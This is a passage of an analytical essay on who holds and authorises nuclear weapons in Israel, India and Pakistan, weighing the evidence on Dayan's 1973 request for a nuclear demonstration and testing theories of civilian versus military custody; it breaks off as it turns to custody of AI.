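At 5 a.m. on 6 October 1973, Zvi Zur told Shalheveth Freier, the head of the Minhal, to expect war by evening. Freier first ordered his staff to let no paper leave the offices without his personal approval, Cohen reports. Like Dostrovsky before him, Freier answered both to the prime minister, now Golda Meir, and, through Zur, to the defence minister, Moshe Dayan.

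Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. Within a day Egypt held the east bank of the Suez Canal and Syria had taken much of the Golan Heights. Dayan had been so confident on the morning of the attack that he opposed calling up all the reserves. On 7 October he visited both fronts and came back talking about the end of "the Third Temple", meaning the State of Israel.

### The afternoon of 7 October

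Meir met her war cabinet at 2.50 p.m. Cohen (2013), in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War*, follows the official minutes, which Israel released in 2010. Dayan wanted to retreat to new lines and to tell soldiers in posts the army could not reach to break out or surrender. He believed that the Arab armies meant to conquer the whole country. Meir and Yigal Allon, another member of the war cabinet, saw no reason why those armies would stop. The minutes end at 4.20, when the formal meeting closed and the chief of staff and the aides left.

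The account of what came next is from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to Israel Galili, the remaining member of the war cabinet. He said Dayan asked Meir to let Freier start preparing a nuclear demonstration, an explosion that would frighten Egypt and Syria without hitting a target. Dayan wanted to save about half a day in case the demonstration became necessary, but he was not asking to carry it out. Freier was there to brief the ministers on the details, but never did. The other ministers urged Meir to refuse, and she did.

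Azaryahu did not say what kind of explosion Dayan had in mind. Cohen guesses it would have been one or more bursts high above empty parts of Egypt or Syria, soon after dark, so that people in Cairo and Damascus would see them. An underground test would have taken more than half a day to set up and might not have impressed anyone. He also thinks it plausible that Israel had ten to twenty plutonium bombs, most of them for its Mirage aircraft.

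### How good the evidence is

Azaryahu recorded his account in January 2008, when he was 91, ten months before he died. He could not give the date of the meeting, which Cohen worked out. Azaryahu was wrong about when the chief of staff was present, and he misplaced a discussion about sending a minister to the northern front, which took place at another meeting. Cohen calls him an eyewitness, but he seems to have heard the story from Galili, who told him as the meeting broke up that he had never experienced anything like it. Galili had opposed Dayan on nuclear weapons since 1962, so he was not a neutral source.

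The testimony is still fairly good evidence that Dayan asked and Meir refused. Azaryahu is a named witness who worked for one of the four ministers in the room, he had told Cohen the same story before, and his account fits Dayan's mood in the minutes. But it gives little information about what happened elsewhere that day.

In a 2013 study for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, Cohen and several co-authors, including Elbridge Colby, concluded that Israel probably took some early steps to ready its nuclear weapons, or the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, mainly on 7 October. They judged that these steps were precautions and not a signal to Washington or the Arab states. Cohen refers to evidence that nuclear assets were moved to air bases. This suggests to him that Dayan, probably through Zur, had acted before the meeting, possibly with Meir's knowledge,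 though he finds no solid evidence either way.

This is the most careful account, but it is not independent of Azaryahu's, because Cohen recorded the interview and helped write the study. Some outside support comes from William Quandt, who dealt with the Middle East on the US National Security Council during the war and confirmed in 1991 that American intelligence had noticed some kind of alert of Israel's Jericho missiles. Cohen replies that those missiles were not yet fully ready for a nuclear role. Israel probably made some preparations, but nobody has established who ordered them.

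The American journalist Seymour Hersh went much further in his 1991 book *The Samson Option*. He claimed that on 8 October Meir's ministers decided to arm the nuclear arsenal and choose targets for it, and that they told Washington in order to force an emergency airlift of weapons. He called this "nuclear blackmail" and cited an unnamed Israeli official. An unsigned 1976 article in *Time* magazine had already claimed that Meir ordered the assembly of 13 bombs.

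Freier publicly denied Hersh's story, and so did Yuval Ne'eman, who handled strategic communications with the United States for Dayan during the war. Their denials are weak evidence, because Israel's policy of opacity would have required them to deny a true story too, and Freier refused to say which details were wrong. Cohen also points out that the minutes of the 8 October meeting do not mention nuclear weapons, but this is also weak evidence, since he believes ministers would never have raised the subject while someone was taking notes. His better argument is that Israel's leaders began that day optimistic about their coming counter-attack and had little reason to arm the bombs.

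Hersh may be right that Israel raised its readiness. But no identifiable witness has confirmed the decision to arm the weapons or the threat to Washington, so the blackmail claim is the weakest of the three accounts.

### Half a day to refuse

Because the Minhal kept the cores apart from the aircraft, no single order could have launched a nuclear strike that afternoon. A small trained team had to assemble the bombs, and Cohen thinks that gathering the team and finishing the assembly could easily have taken more than half a day. By the evening of 7 October it was clear that the Egyptians would not break through in Sinai, and enough Israeli forces had gathered on the Golan. The case for a demonstration had weakened before the Minhal could have finished preparing one.

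Dayan presented his request as a modest one, "just to shorten the timetable". But if the Minhal had assembled a bomb that afternoon, the ministers would have had far less time to reconsider a later order to use it. Indian prime ministers face a similar choice about when to assemble their warheads.

The separation did not settle who could order the earlier steps. After Meir took office, officials replaced the hurried paper of 1967 with a secret agreement that insiders called "the constitution". According to Cohen, it listed the actions that the defence minister could approve alone, those that needed the prime minister, and those that needed the cabinet or its security committee. The text is still classified, so it is unclear whether a defence minister could move nuclear assets to an air base without the prime minister's consent. If not, Dayan and Zur either had Meir's consent or exceeded their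 authority.

Freier's position made this worse because orders could reach him from either Meir, through her military secretary, or Dayan, through Zur. Cohen doesn't know which of them directed Freier that day. An official in his position could obey a defence ministry instruction in good faith without knowing whether the prime minister had agreed to it.

In 2019 Cohen thought that Dayan might have acted on his own initiative, but in a later article in Hebrew he wrote that any change in the status of the nuclear assets needed the prime minister's approval and that Dayan accepted her authority. Dayan's request to Meir supports the later view, but he could have moved some equipment on his own and then asked her permission for the rest.

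The army as an institution had almost no part in the argument. Most senior officers were not allowed to know about nuclear matters, and the subject hardly came up in discussions at the army's underground headquarters. Dayan, the civilian defence minister and a retired general, pressed for nuclear preparations, and Meir, the civilian prime minister, refused. Keeping soldiers away from the cores would not have stopped Dayan if Meir had agreed with him.

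### Coded locks and "special means"

Israel had most of its present system in place by the mid-1980s. Cohen's chapter in the book by Born and colleagues repeats a claim that Israel fitted permissive action links (coded locks) to its warheads in the 1980s, and in 2019 he extended the period to the 1990s, but he says only that people believe this. The locks would matter most once a complete weapon had left the civilians' store, because until then the weapon lacks its core and cannot be used. Outsiders do not know who holds the codes.

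During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, which allegedly put its nuclear forces on alert for the third time. The war also led to a larger change. That August, the defence minister, Moshe Arens, and his director-general, David Ivry, apparently concluded that the separation between the civilian agency and the armed forces was too rigid. They wanted ministry staff to support the minister's role in using the weapons, so Arens set up a secret directorate for "special means", a euphemism for nuclear weapons.

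The new chief of staff, Ehud Barak, wanted the directorate inside the army and under his command. Arens later said Barak threatened to resign over it. Arens refused and argued that no country put such a body under its military, a claim Cohen thinks was probably inaccurate. They settled on a joint office of the ministry and the army. Amos Lapidot, a former air force commander, was its first head. He held the post as a civilian, with a serving brigadier general as his deputy. His successors were also retired generals.

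The directorate gave the armed forces a permanent place in a system that Ben-Gurion had designed to exclude them. Its officers helped to run the defence minister's half of the arrangement, for which he had depended on Zur in 1973. Nothing published suggests that they took custody of the cores.

### The end of the Minhal

The government abolished the Minhal, a secret agency inside the defence ministry that the head of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission also had to run, while Shaul Horev, a retired rear admiral, was the commission's director-general, between 2007 and 2015. In February 2011 the commission briefly acknowledged a reform on its website, saying that the government had reaffirmed the prime minister's responsibility for nuclear matters and settled how the commission would work with other ministries.

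Cohen has given two versions of what happened to the Minhal's powers. In 2019 he wrote that the commission became the only body overseeing Israel's nuclear affairs, under the prime minister. In the later Hebrew article he wrote that some powers went to the commission and others to the special-means directorate and the chief of staff, but he does not say which. The powers given to the directorate and the chief of staff may have been minor, such as preparing the aircraft, but if they included any control over the cores, the army would have gained the role it lacked in 1973.

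The physical separation seems to have survived the reform, since the American researchers whose estimate The National described in November 2026 still think the warheads are disassembled. They also think only one or two of Israel's F-16 squadrons probably have a nuclear role. But they work from satellite images and public documents, which can't show whether civilians or soldiers guard an underground store.

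Israel has also built an underground command centre beneath the government offices in Jerusalem, with living quarters and communications for a national emergency. The security cabinet, a committee of senior ministers, first met there in May 2018. Cohen presumes that the centre is one of the hubs for controlling nuclear weapons. The centre would make it harder for an enemy to prevent a valid order by killing the leaders, and it would give ministers a safe place to debate an order before issuing it.

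### The second person

The clearest public statement about who must agree to a nuclear decision comes from Barak, a former prime minister, defence minister and chief of staff. He told a *Haaretz* podcast in March 2019 that two people take every decision on what he called strategic matters, and that no one had taken a significant one alone for decades. The two are normally the prime minister and the defence minister.

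Israeli prime ministers have often been their own defence ministers, as Ben-Gurion and Eshkol were. According to Barak, the prime minister must then appoint another minister as the second person. He said that when Shimon Peres took over both posts after Yitzhak Rabin's assassination in November 1995, Peres and the attorney general looked for a minister who understood the strategic systems. They named Barak, who had just become foreign minister, because he was the only one who did. When Barak held both posts, he and the attorney general named David Levy. Barak said that Rabin had earlier appointed Peres in the same way.

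Cohen infers from these cases that the foreign minister automatically becomes the second person. Barak's account of 1995 suggests a looser rule, because he says he was chosen for what he knew. This matters in a sudden succession, when a new prime minister might have nobody in the cabinet who understands the weapons, and training a replacement could take days that a crisis would not allow.

It is also unclear how much power the second person has. Barak said that two people take the decision, which suggests that either can block it. But he also said that Peres could decide nothing without coordinating and consulting with him, and a leader who only has to consult can overrule an objection. Cohen compares Israel's system with the "double key" that he attributes to Britain and Russia, and contrasts it with the American system, in which the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.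 The comparison with the double key holds only if Israel's second minister has a veto.

Even a veto's strength would depend partly on who held it. Dayan, whom Eshkol had to accept in 1967, had a reputation and supporters of his own. A second person whom the prime minister picks, and can dismiss, would find it harder to refuse. Involving the attorney general adds a witness, but Barak did not say that the attorney general could reject the choice.

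Barak also had reasons to stress the rule in 2019, when he was discussing how Benjamin Netanyahu had consented to a German sale of submarines to Egypt without telling his defence minister. But Barak had experienced the arrangement from both sides, first as the second person and then as a prime minister who had to appoint one, and his examples are specific enough to make his account credible. The written procedures he mentioned are secret. Cohen already believed, from earlier research, that no one person could activate the system. Hersh's older claim that arming a weapon needed the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of staff, and later also the head of the air force, is unconfirmed.

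### Submarines and civilian custody

Israel decided in the early 1990s to build a force at sea that could survive an attack and strike back. Senior officers had resisted the idea for years, until Germany offered to pay much of the cost of the first three submarines. The National reports that Israel now has six Dolphin-class submarines, which "may" have nuclear capabilities. The diesel-electric boats are based near Haifa. Libnanews' *Israeli nuclear* reports that the German builder and Israel's defence ministry announced on 1 September 2026 that one of them, INS *Drakon*, had left for Israel. Soha's *Hé lộ quy mô khổng lồ của kho vũ khí hạt nhân* reports that three submarines of a new class should replace some of the older boats in the early 2030s.

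Netanyahu said in 2017 that the submarines guaranteed the existence of the state. Foreign reports say they can carry Popeye nuclear cruise missiles. But the American researchers consider the missiles' rumoured range of 1,000 kilometres exaggerated, according to ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה*.

A rule that keeps cores away from launchers is hard to apply to a submarine, for the same reasons as in India. In 2019 Cohen asked whether Israel's submarines carry nuclear weapons, whether the weapons are assembled, and whether sailors or civilians maintain them, but he had no answers. In the later article he thought it reasonable to assume that the separation still applied, but offered no evidence.

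Israel could keep the submarines unarmed in peacetime and load them in a crisis, which would preserve civilian custody until they sailed. The commission could instead send its own employees on patrol with the cores, an arrangement like the Shimshon plan of 1967, except that the civilians would spend weeks under a naval captain's command. If the navy sails with complete missiles and no civilians, sailors have custody. The public record does not show which of these Israel does, so outsiders cannot tell whether submarines have ended civilian custody.

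The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 have not settled the matter. In the 2026 war a Dolphin submarine surfaced off the coast. The Israeli army reportedly called this routine and cleared a photograph of it for publication, but the photograph can't show what was in the submarine's missile tubes. The surfacing and the photograph may have been a signal to Iran, as the submarines' occasional passages through the Suez Canal probably were.

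The 2026 war made some American politicians less willing to keep quiet about Israel's nuclear capabilities. In May, 30 Democrats in Congress wrote to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, demanding an end to the official silence. At a House hearing in June, Rubio said that most countries believed Israel had nuclear weapons, but that Israel had never acknowledged them and the United States did not discuss the subject in those terms in its foreign policy.

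### Who oversees the agency

No statute establishes the Israel Atomic Energy Commission or the two-minister rule. Oversight began around 1962, when Ben-Gurion set up a committee of seven senior members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, to approve the nuclear budget. They received secret briefings and could not take notes. Cohen thinks Ben-Gurion wanted legal cover from them more than supervision.

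Since the late 1970s the Knesset's foreign affairs and defence committee has had a subcommittee, with a classified name, that apparently deals only with nuclear matters. Yuval Steinitz, a former chairman of the full committee, said the government briefs it on nearly everything. But the Knesset has no experts of its own to check what the government tells it. In 2004 a panel of a former minister and two former chiefs of staff called oversight of the defence establishment "partial, flawed and arbitrary".

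The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, has stronger powers. A 1988 law let the office examine policy as well as spending, and in the 1990s it placed permanent staff at Dimona. But it publishes none of their findings and withholds some of its nuclear reports even from the Knesset, so voters cannot check whether the auditors are doing a good job.

Israeli newspapers do not supply the missing information. The military censor reviews articles on nuclear weapons before publication and changes their wording, often by adding "according to foreign sources". ynet's report on the American estimate of November 2026 notes that the censor approved it. Cohen also blames the news organisations. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the censor could block only material that was nearly certain to damage national security, yet no Israeli news organisation has gone to court to defend its right to use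 the forbidden words. Editors seem relieved that someone else makes the decision.

### The argument over a nuclear law

In *Nuclear Legislation for Israel*, a 2009 article for the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, Cohen proposed a law to govern the commission. He argued that it would show that the rule of law reaches even the most sensitive part of national security, and would publicly define something that nobody had ever defined. He credited the existing system with caution and with keeping civilians in charge, but objected that its authority came from secret government decisions.

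In the summer of 2016 a group of citizens including Cohen asked the High Court to make the government legislate. They relied on Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy who argued in the 1980s that decisions about nuclear weapons, the most fateful a country makes, had largely escaped democratic control. The state asked the court to dismiss the petition without a hearing. It argued that judges could not order a prime minister to pass a law, and that a government may act under its general powers where no statute exists. It also said that the commission already had adequate rules and that a law could harm the policy of opacity.

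Unusually, the court held a hearing, on 7 September 2017. Part of it took place behind closed doors, with the state's lawyers present but not the petitioners. The judges dismissed the petition twelve days later. They said the need for a law was an important question that the legislature should examine seriously, but they found no legal ground to intervene.

Defenders of the present system can point out that it has kept the bomb under civilian leaders for more than half a century, and that in 1973 Meir refused Dayan even though no statute gave her the power to do so. Opacity has spared Israel an open quarrel with the United States and given its neighbours less reason to openly seek the bomb. Most Israelis support the policy and think closed meetings are the right place to discuss it. Freier worried about the lack of a law and tried to make up for it with internal review panels of trusted former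 insiders.

A law could state who heads the commission, who the second person is when one leader holds both posts, and who takes over if the prime minister dies, without saying that Israel has any nuclear warheads. This weakens the argument that such a law would harm Israel's policy of opacity. Israel passed a public law for its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, in 2002, and the service still keeps its operations secret.

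A law alone would not have prevented the confusion of 1973. Meir and Dayan already had a written agreement on their powers, and a secret text can be as precise as a public one. But a later government would need a Knesset vote to change a statute, and outsiders could notice if a leader ignored it. Supporters of secrecy have to trust that each new prime minister will follow rules that very few people have read. When Cohen's Hebrew article appeared, several years after the judgment, the Knesset had still not passed such a law.

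## What explains who holds the weapons

Pakistan has published more law about its nuclear weapons than India or Israel, and that law puts an elected prime minister at the head of the system. Yet soldiers keep Pakistan's warheads, while civilians in India and Israel probably still keep the cores of most of their countries' warheads. An explanation has to account for that difference and for the changes within each country.

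### Nine dates compared

| | Custody of the warhead | Custody of the launcher | Operational command | Use authority | Power to appoint | Outside oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1994 | Probably the laboratories, with soldiers guarding the sites | Armed forces | No working system | Vaguely defined | President appoints the army chief | None known |
| Pakistan, 2010 | Strategic Plans Division | Armed forces | National Command Authority or chairman of the joint chiefs | National Command Authority, through the prime minister | Prime minister, on the chairman's recommendation | Parliament avoids the subject |
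| Pakistan, 2026 | Strategic Plans Division | Armed forces | Army chief, as Chief of Defence Forces | National Command Authority, through the prime minister | Prime minister, on the army chief's recommendation | Twelve minutes of debate on the new law |
| India, 1994 | Civilian scientists in two organisations | Air force | None organised | Prime minister | Civilian government | None known |
| India, 2003 | Civilian scientists in two organisations | Armed forces | Strategic Forces Command | Political Council under the prime minister | Civilian government | No special law or committee |
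| India, 2026 | Scientists for older weapons, probably the navy for some at sea | Armed forces | Strategic Forces Command | Political Council under the prime minister | Civilian government | No special law or committee |
| Israel, May 1967 | Minhal | Air force | Head of the Minhal and chief of staff | Prime minister | Prime minister | Seven Knesset members, in secret |
| Israel, October 1973 | Minhal | Armed forces | Unclear | Prime minister | Prime minister and defence minister | Knesset members, in secret |
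| Israel, 2026 | Probably civilians, unknown at sea | Armed forces | Secret, with a joint civilian and army office | Prime minister and a second minister | Civilian ministers | Knesset subcommittee and State Comptroller, in secret |

The Israeli entries are the least certain, and none of the nine dates falls in the years when Musharraf, a serving general, headed the National Command Authority.

In all three countries, the armed forces held the launchers on every date examined. Where authority to use the weapons was defined, it formally belonged to a civilian. The countries differ most in who holds the warheads and in how appointments are made. Only Pakistan's prime minister needs a general's recommendation for appointments.

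Custody of warheads has also moved from civilians to soldiers, in Pakistan around 2000 and probably in part in India since. Civilians have not taken it back in any of the three countries. In the United States, too, it passed from a civilian agency to the armed forces.

### Feaver's two pressures

The American political scientist Peter Feaver offered an early explanation in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Reliable information about the new nuclear states was scarce, so he reasoned from general principles and left testing for later. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux summarises and disputes the two main parts of Feaver's explanation.

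One part of the explanation is what Feaver called time-urgency, the degree to which a state believes its weapons must be ready for rapid use. A small country with few weapons and a nuclear-armed enemy could lose its whole arsenal in one attack. Feaver expected such a country to choose delegative control, so that its officers could fire in time.

The other part of the explanation is the relationship between civilians and soldiers. If civilian rule is secure, leaders can trust their officers to obey and can give them the weapons, which makes the arsenal harder to destroy. If it is insecure, leaders keep the weapons under their own control so that no rival at home can exploit them.

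When Arceneaux tested these ideas on South Asia in 2015, he found the reverse of what the second predicts. Civilian control of the armed forces is strong in India, yet the government kept the warheads away from soldiers. It is weak in Pakistan, where the army has the warheads and plans to release them early in a crisis. He later called these "most-likely" cases, meaning that civil-military relations in the two countries differ so much that Feaver's idea should work there if it works anywhere. Israel does not fit either, because its leaders kept the cores from the army although the country has no history of military rule.

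Time-urgency is not a much better explanation. India borders two nuclear-armed states that could strike it quickly, yet its government has still preferred tight control. Pakistan does plan to hand over weapons early, but Arceneaux argues that this is because it fears Indian tanks rather than an Indian nuclear strike. Israel does fit the explanation, because its enemies had no nuclear weapons and it could safely keep its own in parts.

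Feaver's idea about civilians and soldiers may be sounder than its record in South Asia suggests. It depends on trust, which the absence of coups measures poorly. Indian politicians had little to fear from their generals but excluded them anyway, so India could count as a country with secure civilian rule and low trust, which would fit Feaver's reasoning. To test this, a researcher would have to measure trust without looking at who holds the warheads, which is harder than counting coups.

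### Arceneaux's decision tree

In his own theory, Arceneaux asks when a state delegates the ability to fire nuclear weapons, rather than whether it does, since every state must eventually give that ability to a crew. Under delegative control, as he redefines it, officers can fire in peacetime. Under assertive control, they get that ability only late in a crisis. Under conditional control, which falls between the two, leaders hold everything centrally in peacetime but assemble the weapons and hand them over early in a crisis. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, also argued that the useful question is when a state delegates, and that the answer depends on its nuclear strategy.

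Arceneaux then asks up to three questions about each country. The first is whether it faces a nearby and conventionally superior enemy. "Nearby" means that the distances are short and the terrain lets an army advance, and "superior" means a decisive advantage in numbers or quality. A country in that position needs its enemy to believe that even a limited invasion could turn nuclear, so it has to give its officers the weapons early.

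Next he asks whether the regime faces serious threats at home, such as coups, armed rebellion or mass protest. Leaders under such threats want to deny the weapons to their rivals, keep the prestige that comes with them, and protect them from theft, all of which favour central control. A strong enemy without serious threats at home therefore leads to delegative control, serious threats at home without a strong enemy lead to assertive control, and both together lead to conditional control.

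The armed forces' autonomy matters only in a country with neither problem. Arceneaux assumes that officers want to control their own weapons and will get that control if they are used to running their own affairs. High autonomy then leads to delegative control and low autonomy to assertive control.

He developed this approach in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019). It reverses the emphasis of his 2015 paper, which found that strategic threats explained little and the army's role in politics explained a great deal. The later approach puts relations between civilians and soldiers last. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) keeps the broader premise that weaknesses in command and control make it harder for a country to retaliate after a first strike than many strategists assume.

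### His evidence from three countries

Arceneaux argues that India faces no major external or internal threat. Mountains protect the border with China, and India is stronger than Pakistan. Caste conflict and nationalist movements have not endangered the political order. The remaining factor, the autonomy of the armed forces, is low. After independence the government abolished the post of commander-in-chief and put the defence ministry between the generals and the politicians. For decades it also refused to appoint a chief of defence staff.

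His interviews with retired officers and officials support this. Admiral Prakash told him that politicians feared that access to nuclear weapons would give the armed forces unacceptable leverage at home. Another retired admiral pointed out that commanders of the Strategic Forces Command often return to another post afterwards, so they can't risk quarrelling with civilians. According to Arceneaux, the prime minister's office must directly authorise each of India's four steps of readiness: arming the weapons, dispersing them, joining them to their launchers and releasing them to military control.

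He expects assertive control to continue as India deploys sealed missiles and submarines, because codes and civilian orders can replace physical separation. Several of his interviewees said technical controls exist but gave no details. Their accounts are useful evidence that Indian weapons now have some kind of lock, but most come from people with a professional interest in reassuring him.

Pakistan faces both a stronger military rival and the risk of a coup. From 1998, India spent on average more than 44 billion dollars a year on its armed forces and Pakistan about 8 billion. Feroz Khan told Arceneaux that an Indian offensive would achieve a decisive breakthrough within one to two weeks. Arceneaux also counts four successful military takeovers in Pakistan since independence. The theory therefore points to conditional control, and Arceneaux classifies Pakistan that way.

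That classification depends on what would happen in a crisis. Khalid Kidwai has said that Pakistani weapons have locks that need a twelve-digit code. But Arceneaux cites analysts who think technical teams at the bases could bypass the locks. Arceneaux also cites a 2003 article in which Khan wrote that the custodians must be "technically self-sufficient" enough to launch without orders. Mahmud Durrani, a retired general, suggested in 2004 that the codes are kept at the bases. If these accounts are still correct, central control would weaken earlier in a war than Pakistan's officials claim. But the accounts are old and describe a system that had existed for only a few years.

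Britain is Arceneaux's example of delegative control. In 1948 ministers asked the chiefs of staff to plan for the coming bomb, and the chiefs set up a committee of senior officers only. The Royal Air Force received every component, including the cores, on military advice, and its bombs had no electronic locks. British submarines have carried complete missiles since 1969. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the crew what to do if it loses contact with the government, and the letter is kept in a safe on board. Only the prime minister may authorise a launch, but the crew can physically carry one out.

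Arceneaux classifies Britain as domestically stable, with autonomous armed forces, and safe from invasion because of the Channel and its allies. Under his theory, such a country should delegate, as Britain did. But the theory also expects delegation in a stable country with a nearby superior enemy, so Britain would still have fitted if he had treated the Soviet Union as that enemy. The British case therefore does not show whether external threat or the autonomy of the armed forces explains delegation.

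### Where the theory falls short

Arceneaux claims nine correct predictions out of ten, or eight out of nine without North Korea, where information is scarce. This fit is impressive but less surprising than it sounds, because he knew most of the outcomes when he built the theory, and it uses three yes-or-no questions and five possible end points to explain only ten cases. Some answers to those questions are also matters of judgement. If he had decided that China was a nearby superior enemy, the theory would have been wrong about India.

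Of the three countries, Israel is probably the one that doesn't fit the theory. Its governments have faced no serious threat of overthrow, and its generals have long had great influence over ordinary defence policy. The theory therefore predicts delegation, whether or not Israel's neighbours counted as superior in 1967, but the Minhal kept the cores.

More fundamentally, Arceneaux explains when officers in the field can fire, but not who controls the weapons at the centre before then. A general who keeps every warhead under his own guard exercises assertive control just as much as a prime minister who leaves them with scientists. For Pakistan, the theory's answer depends on India's strength and the regime's insecurity, not on the army's autonomy, so it would be the same if a civilian agency held the stored warheads. The laws of 2025 and 2026 changed who commands the forces at the centre,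 but this does not change the answer to any of Arceneaux's three questions.

### Regime type

A simpler explanation is that democracies give the bomb to civilians and other regimes leave it with soldiers. Pakistan is a good test of this because it has switched between elected and military government several times while its enemy, its army and its geography stayed much the same.

Regime type alone does not explain who controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Elected governments came back in 1988 and 2008, but control did not return to civilians either time, and army headquarters received the programme's records in 1993 under a civilian government. The coups of 1977 and 1999 each strengthened the generals' position, and later elections did not reverse this.

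One can reasonably argue that Pakistan's elected governments were never fully democratic, since presidents and generals could remove them. But if a government must control its army to count as democratic, then control of the army explains custody, and elections add nothing to the explanation.

India and Israel fit the simple version on custody, since both are democracies in which civilians keep the weapons. But Britain is also a democracy, and its armed forces have held complete weapons for most of the nuclear age.

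Democracy explains oversight even less well. Indian voters know more about their country's system than Israeli voters do about theirs, but some Israeli legislators, who receive secret briefings, probably know more than any Indian legislator outside the government.

### The danger of arguing in a circle

The army's dominance of Pakistani politics can explain why it holds the country's nuclear weapons only if the evidence for that dominance is separate from its control of the weapons. The evidence people give typically includes the generals' refusal to share nuclear secrets with Benazir Bhutto, the Strategic Plans Division's monopoly of advice and the army chief's role in nuclear appointments. If this is what dominance means, the explanation is circular.

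To avoid this problem, Arceneaux measures autonomy by who chooses senior commanders, who controls doctrine, deployments and weapons upgrades, and whether officers have a formal role in advising on policy. He considers only conventional forces and general political institutions. This is the right method, but he applies it less strictly to threats to the regime. Part of his evidence for Pakistan's instability is the competition between civilians and generals over the nuclear programme, which is close to what he is trying to explain.

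The argument does not depend on that evidence. Pakistan had a military ruler in the 1960s, before it had a weapons programme. In 1988 the army chief set terms for Benazir Bhutto's appointment that included the choice of president and foreign minister, and Arceneaux adds that she agreed not to alter nuclear policy. Only the condition on nuclear policy is circular as evidence. The others show that the army could dictate to an election winner on subjects unrelated to the bomb.

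The civil-military balance explains well when civilians gained and lost control of Pakistan's nuclear programme. They started it in 1972, just after a lost war had discredited the generals, and lost control of it in a coup five years later. The balance explains less about 1997 to 1999, when Nawaz Sharif was strong enough to make an army chief resign but left the nuclear work at army headquarters. By then the army had the files and the staff, and Sharif had no other organisation to give them to.

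Influence alone is also not enough to gain custody, as Israel's generals had plenty and did not get the nuclear cores. Custody seems to depend on whether the armed forces can refuse or remove a civilian government. Pakistan's could, and nothing suggests that India's or Israel's ever could.

Control of the weapons may also shape the civil-military balance. If Prakash is right that Indian politicians saw the weapons as a lever of power, Pakistan's army must have gained some of its standing from holding them. Although the balance in 1977 can explain what happened to the programme that year, nearly fifty years of army control have partly shaped the balance in 2026.

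### Who founded the programme

Civilians founded all three programmes, so a civilian founder does not guarantee civilian custody. Ben-Gurion's project survived his departure because Eshkol turned it into a permanent agency. India's scientific organisations outlasted successive prime ministers. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, by contrast, ran Pakistan's programme personally and lost power before it had produced a weapon, leaving no civilian institution between the scientists and whoever replaced him.

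The founders of Britain's nuclear programme put officers in charge of planning from the start, and the armed forces have had the weapons ever since. Arceneaux notes that this arrangement outlived the Soviet threat. Early decisions seem to last because the organisation that first holds the weapons acquires the skills and buildings for the job, which makes it the obvious choice to keep holding the weapons.

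This better explains why custody arrangements persist than why they were first chosen. British ministers turned to the chiefs of staff because they already left military planning to them, and Ben-Gurion avoided the army partly because he distrusted some of its commanders. The founding period may be when the civil-military balance matters most, rather than a separate cause.

### What the weapons require

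Aircraft bombs are much easier to store disassembled than missiles on submarines. As Narang observes, a state may have different arrangements for different parts of its force. This is hard to explain with a theory that gives each country a single label.

India provides the best evidence that technology itself affects who holds the weapons. Its government, its enemies and its control over the armed forces changed little between 2003 and 2026, but it acquired submarines and missile canisters, and the navy probably now has custody of some complete warheads. Submarines also led to Britain's navy holding complete warheads, although its air force already held nuclear bombs.

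Technology doesn't fully explain custody. Pakistan also stores its land-based warheads apart from their missiles, and civilians could guard those stores as well as soldiers do. Custody depends partly on who chooses the weapons, because a weapon's technology limits who can hold it. The Indian government ordered the submarines knowing roughly what they would require, and the Pakistani army wanted Nasr so that it could threaten early use.

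### Fear of a coup

Leaders who fear their own officers have a reason to keep the bomb from them. Prakash's account and India's long resistance to a single military chief suggest that this fear mattered there. Kampani's interview with an Indian official is evidence against this, because the official trusted the service chiefs and worried about leaks. Either concern would have led India to exclude its officers, and the record doesn't show which weighed more. In Israel, Ben-Gurion distrusted some commanders, but this was a milder fear than fear of a coup.

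Pakistan is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of a coup produces civilian custody. Its civilians had the most to fear, so they should have held on to the weapons most tightly. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto did keep the army's leaders out of the decisions, but the army overthrew him anyway. An army that can overthrow a government can also take over its nuclear program. Civilians can exclude the armed forces from control of the bomb only where the armed forces accept it, and in those countries the danger of a coup is usually small.

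Fear of a coup explains Zia's choice better than a simple theory of army dominance, under which he would have given the nuclear programme to army headquarters. He had taken power in a coup himself, which may be why he ran the programme mainly through civilians.

### What three countries can prove

These explanations include at least seven possible causes: a stronger enemy, the need for speed, regime type, the civil-military balance, founding, technology and fear of a coup. Pakistan differs from India and Israel in several of these respects at once, since it has had coups and faces a much stronger neighbour. A comparison of only three countries therefore cannot separate the effects of these causes.

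The nine dates aren't nine independent cases either, because each arrangement grew out of the previous one and India and Pakistan react to each other's weapons. The most useful comparisons are the ones where little else changed, such as Pakistan before and after an election. India and Pakistan are also a fair comparison at the outset, because both inherited parts of the same British-led army in 1947 and their civil-military relations then went in opposite directions.

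Three countries are still enough to disprove a claim that one factor always determines who holds the weapons. Pakistan shows that civilian founders or a return to elections don't guarantee civilian custody, and Israel shows that an influential army doesn't always get the weapons. But three cases can't show how much each cause contributes, or whether a fourth country would follow the same pattern.

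North Korea may eventually provide a better test of Arceneaux's theory, because he made his prediction without knowing the result. He expects conditional control there because the country has much stronger enemies and its ruling family fears being overthrown. The little that is public is consistent with this. According to official statements, only the supreme leader can give the final order, but weapons should be ready to fire at any moment. Arceneaux also found no evidence of coded locks. Only a crisis would show when North Korean officers receive complete weapons, and outsiders might not see it even then.

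## What the three cases suggest for newer AI powers

India, Israel and Pakistan are building up advanced AI, as is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has no nuclear weapons. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, said in November 2026 that whoever controls AI could "switch entire countries on or off", according to JNS's *Israel's national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026). If he is even partly right, these governments have to decide who will keep the technology, who may approve its uses and who will appoint the people in charge. The three nuclear cases are relevant to all of these decisions, but some of their lessons apply less well to AI because it differs from a warhead.

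### What custody of AI means

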